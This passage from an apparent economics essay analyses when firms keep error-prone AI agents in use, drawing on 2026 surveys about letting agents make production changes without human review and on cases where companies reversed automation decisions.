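Counting reversals will also miss some mistakes, because going back to human workers costs money. Suppose rehiring and retraining would cost $3 per task when spread over future work. An agent with a 35% error rate costs $25.60 per task including all losses, so the firm should have kept the person, who cost $24. But returning to human work would now cost $27, so the firm does better to keep the agent. The highest error rate the firm should accept has risen from 32% to 37.5%. Agents with error rates between those two figures stay in use even in firms that bear every loss and know the error rates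 exactly.

### Releasing changes without human review

The best evidence on what firms do after a known failure comes from the technology publication VentureBeat, which surveyed companies about their agents three times in the summer of 2026. It asked whether they would let an agent put a change to code or another system into live use if the change had passed automated tests but nobody had reviewed it. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* covers the June results, Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) summarises the July results, and Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports the August results and compares them with July's.

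| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Had an AI feature pass internal tests, then fail a customer | 50% | 49% | 61% of firms that test before release |
| Trust automated tests | 5% | 13% | – |
| Allow unreviewed changes or plan to within a year, among all respondents | 66% | – | 47% |
| The same, among firms that deploy agents | – | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval, among firms that deploy agents | – | 20% | 42% |

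In June, half the respondents had seen an agent or other AI feature pass their tests and then fail a customer, and two thirds either allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 16% of respondents, or about 25 firms, had seen such a failure and had either removed human review or were working towards removing it.

In July the overlap was apparently much larger. According to Renascence, a consultancy, firms that had experienced these failures were moving faster than others to take people out of the decision, and its headline gives the share doing so as 85%. If half of the 108 firms had a failure, 85% of that half is around 45 firms. These firms could be cautious for their size and still produce this result, because the firms that use agents most will have the most failures and also the most to gain from removing review. The result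 therefore doesn't show that they learned nothing from the failures.

Removing review can also be sensible. About half of the June group (34% of all respondents) already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for low-risk agents. Checking isn't worth the effort when a missed error does little harm. Automated tests are also a kind of check, and firms can often undo a bad software change within minutes.

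Removing review is harder to defend when firms distrust the tests that replace it. Only 5% of the June respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint was that test results didn't match what happened in real use. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, which draws on five surveys from the same month, concludes that firms "knowingly" deployed agents before they had the necessary controls. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a larger survey from later in the year, in which over half of 3,600 decision-makers had AI that could act on its own and 87% saw a gap in how they approved and controlled it.

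By August, firms had become more cautious. Among those that deploy agents, the share expecting to keep human approval doubled to 42%. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, which may have affected the results. But within this group, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell, from 88% to 61%. When asked which part of their reliability budget would grow most, 30% chose human review and 21% chose automated tests.

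That retreat fits the view that failures hold firms back, especially since more respondents reported failures in August than in July. But VentureBeat surveyed different volunteers each month, mostly its own readers, and the surveys don't establish what caused the change. VentureBeat also didn't ask whether firms were short of money, so we can't tell whether the firms that kept removing review were the ones that most needed to save.

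### Why some mistakes last longer

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision in about a month, Klarna in about 15 months, and Ford over several years. The order matches how quickly each firm could see the problem. A bank knows within days that its phone queues are growing. Poor service takes longer to affect sales, and a bad part may not fail until the car has been on the road for years. Three cases aren't enough to show a rule, and Commonwealth Bank also had a union that could challenge its figures.

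A firm also loses more the longer it takes to discover that using an agent was a mistake. The agent with a 40% error rate costs a firm that bears every loss $4.40 more per task than a person does, but it seems to save money until its missed errors surface. At 12,000 tasks a year, the firm loses $4,400 if it stops using the agent after a month and $52,800 if it stops after a year. A firm that bears only a quarter of each loss would end the year $55,200 ahead and leave others a total of $108,000 worse off, so it would have no financial reason to stop even if it knew about every error.

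Many firms don't check their agents' work for errors. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% monitored only whether their agents were running, using measures such as speed and cost, while 23% automatically checked whether the output was right. If an agent issued a wrong refund, firms that monitored only whether it was running would find out only if the customer complained.

The publicised reversals are a biased sample because they happened where someone could put pressure on the firm. Klarna's customers could shop elsewhere, the bank's staff had a union, and regulators can make Ford recall its cars. Michigan's fraud software and Australia's Robodebt lasted longer and did more damage, partly because the people accused had no such power. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges something similar about a private company.

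There is not yet a well-documented case of a private firm that measured an AI agent's error rate, found that customers or outsiders bore most of the losses, and kept using the agent. Such a firm would have little reason to publish the figures, and the people it harmed might not know an agent was involved. The closest evidence is VentureBeat's survey, in which some respondents knew their agents had failed customers and kept removing human review. But the survey did not record how often those agents failed or who bore the losses.
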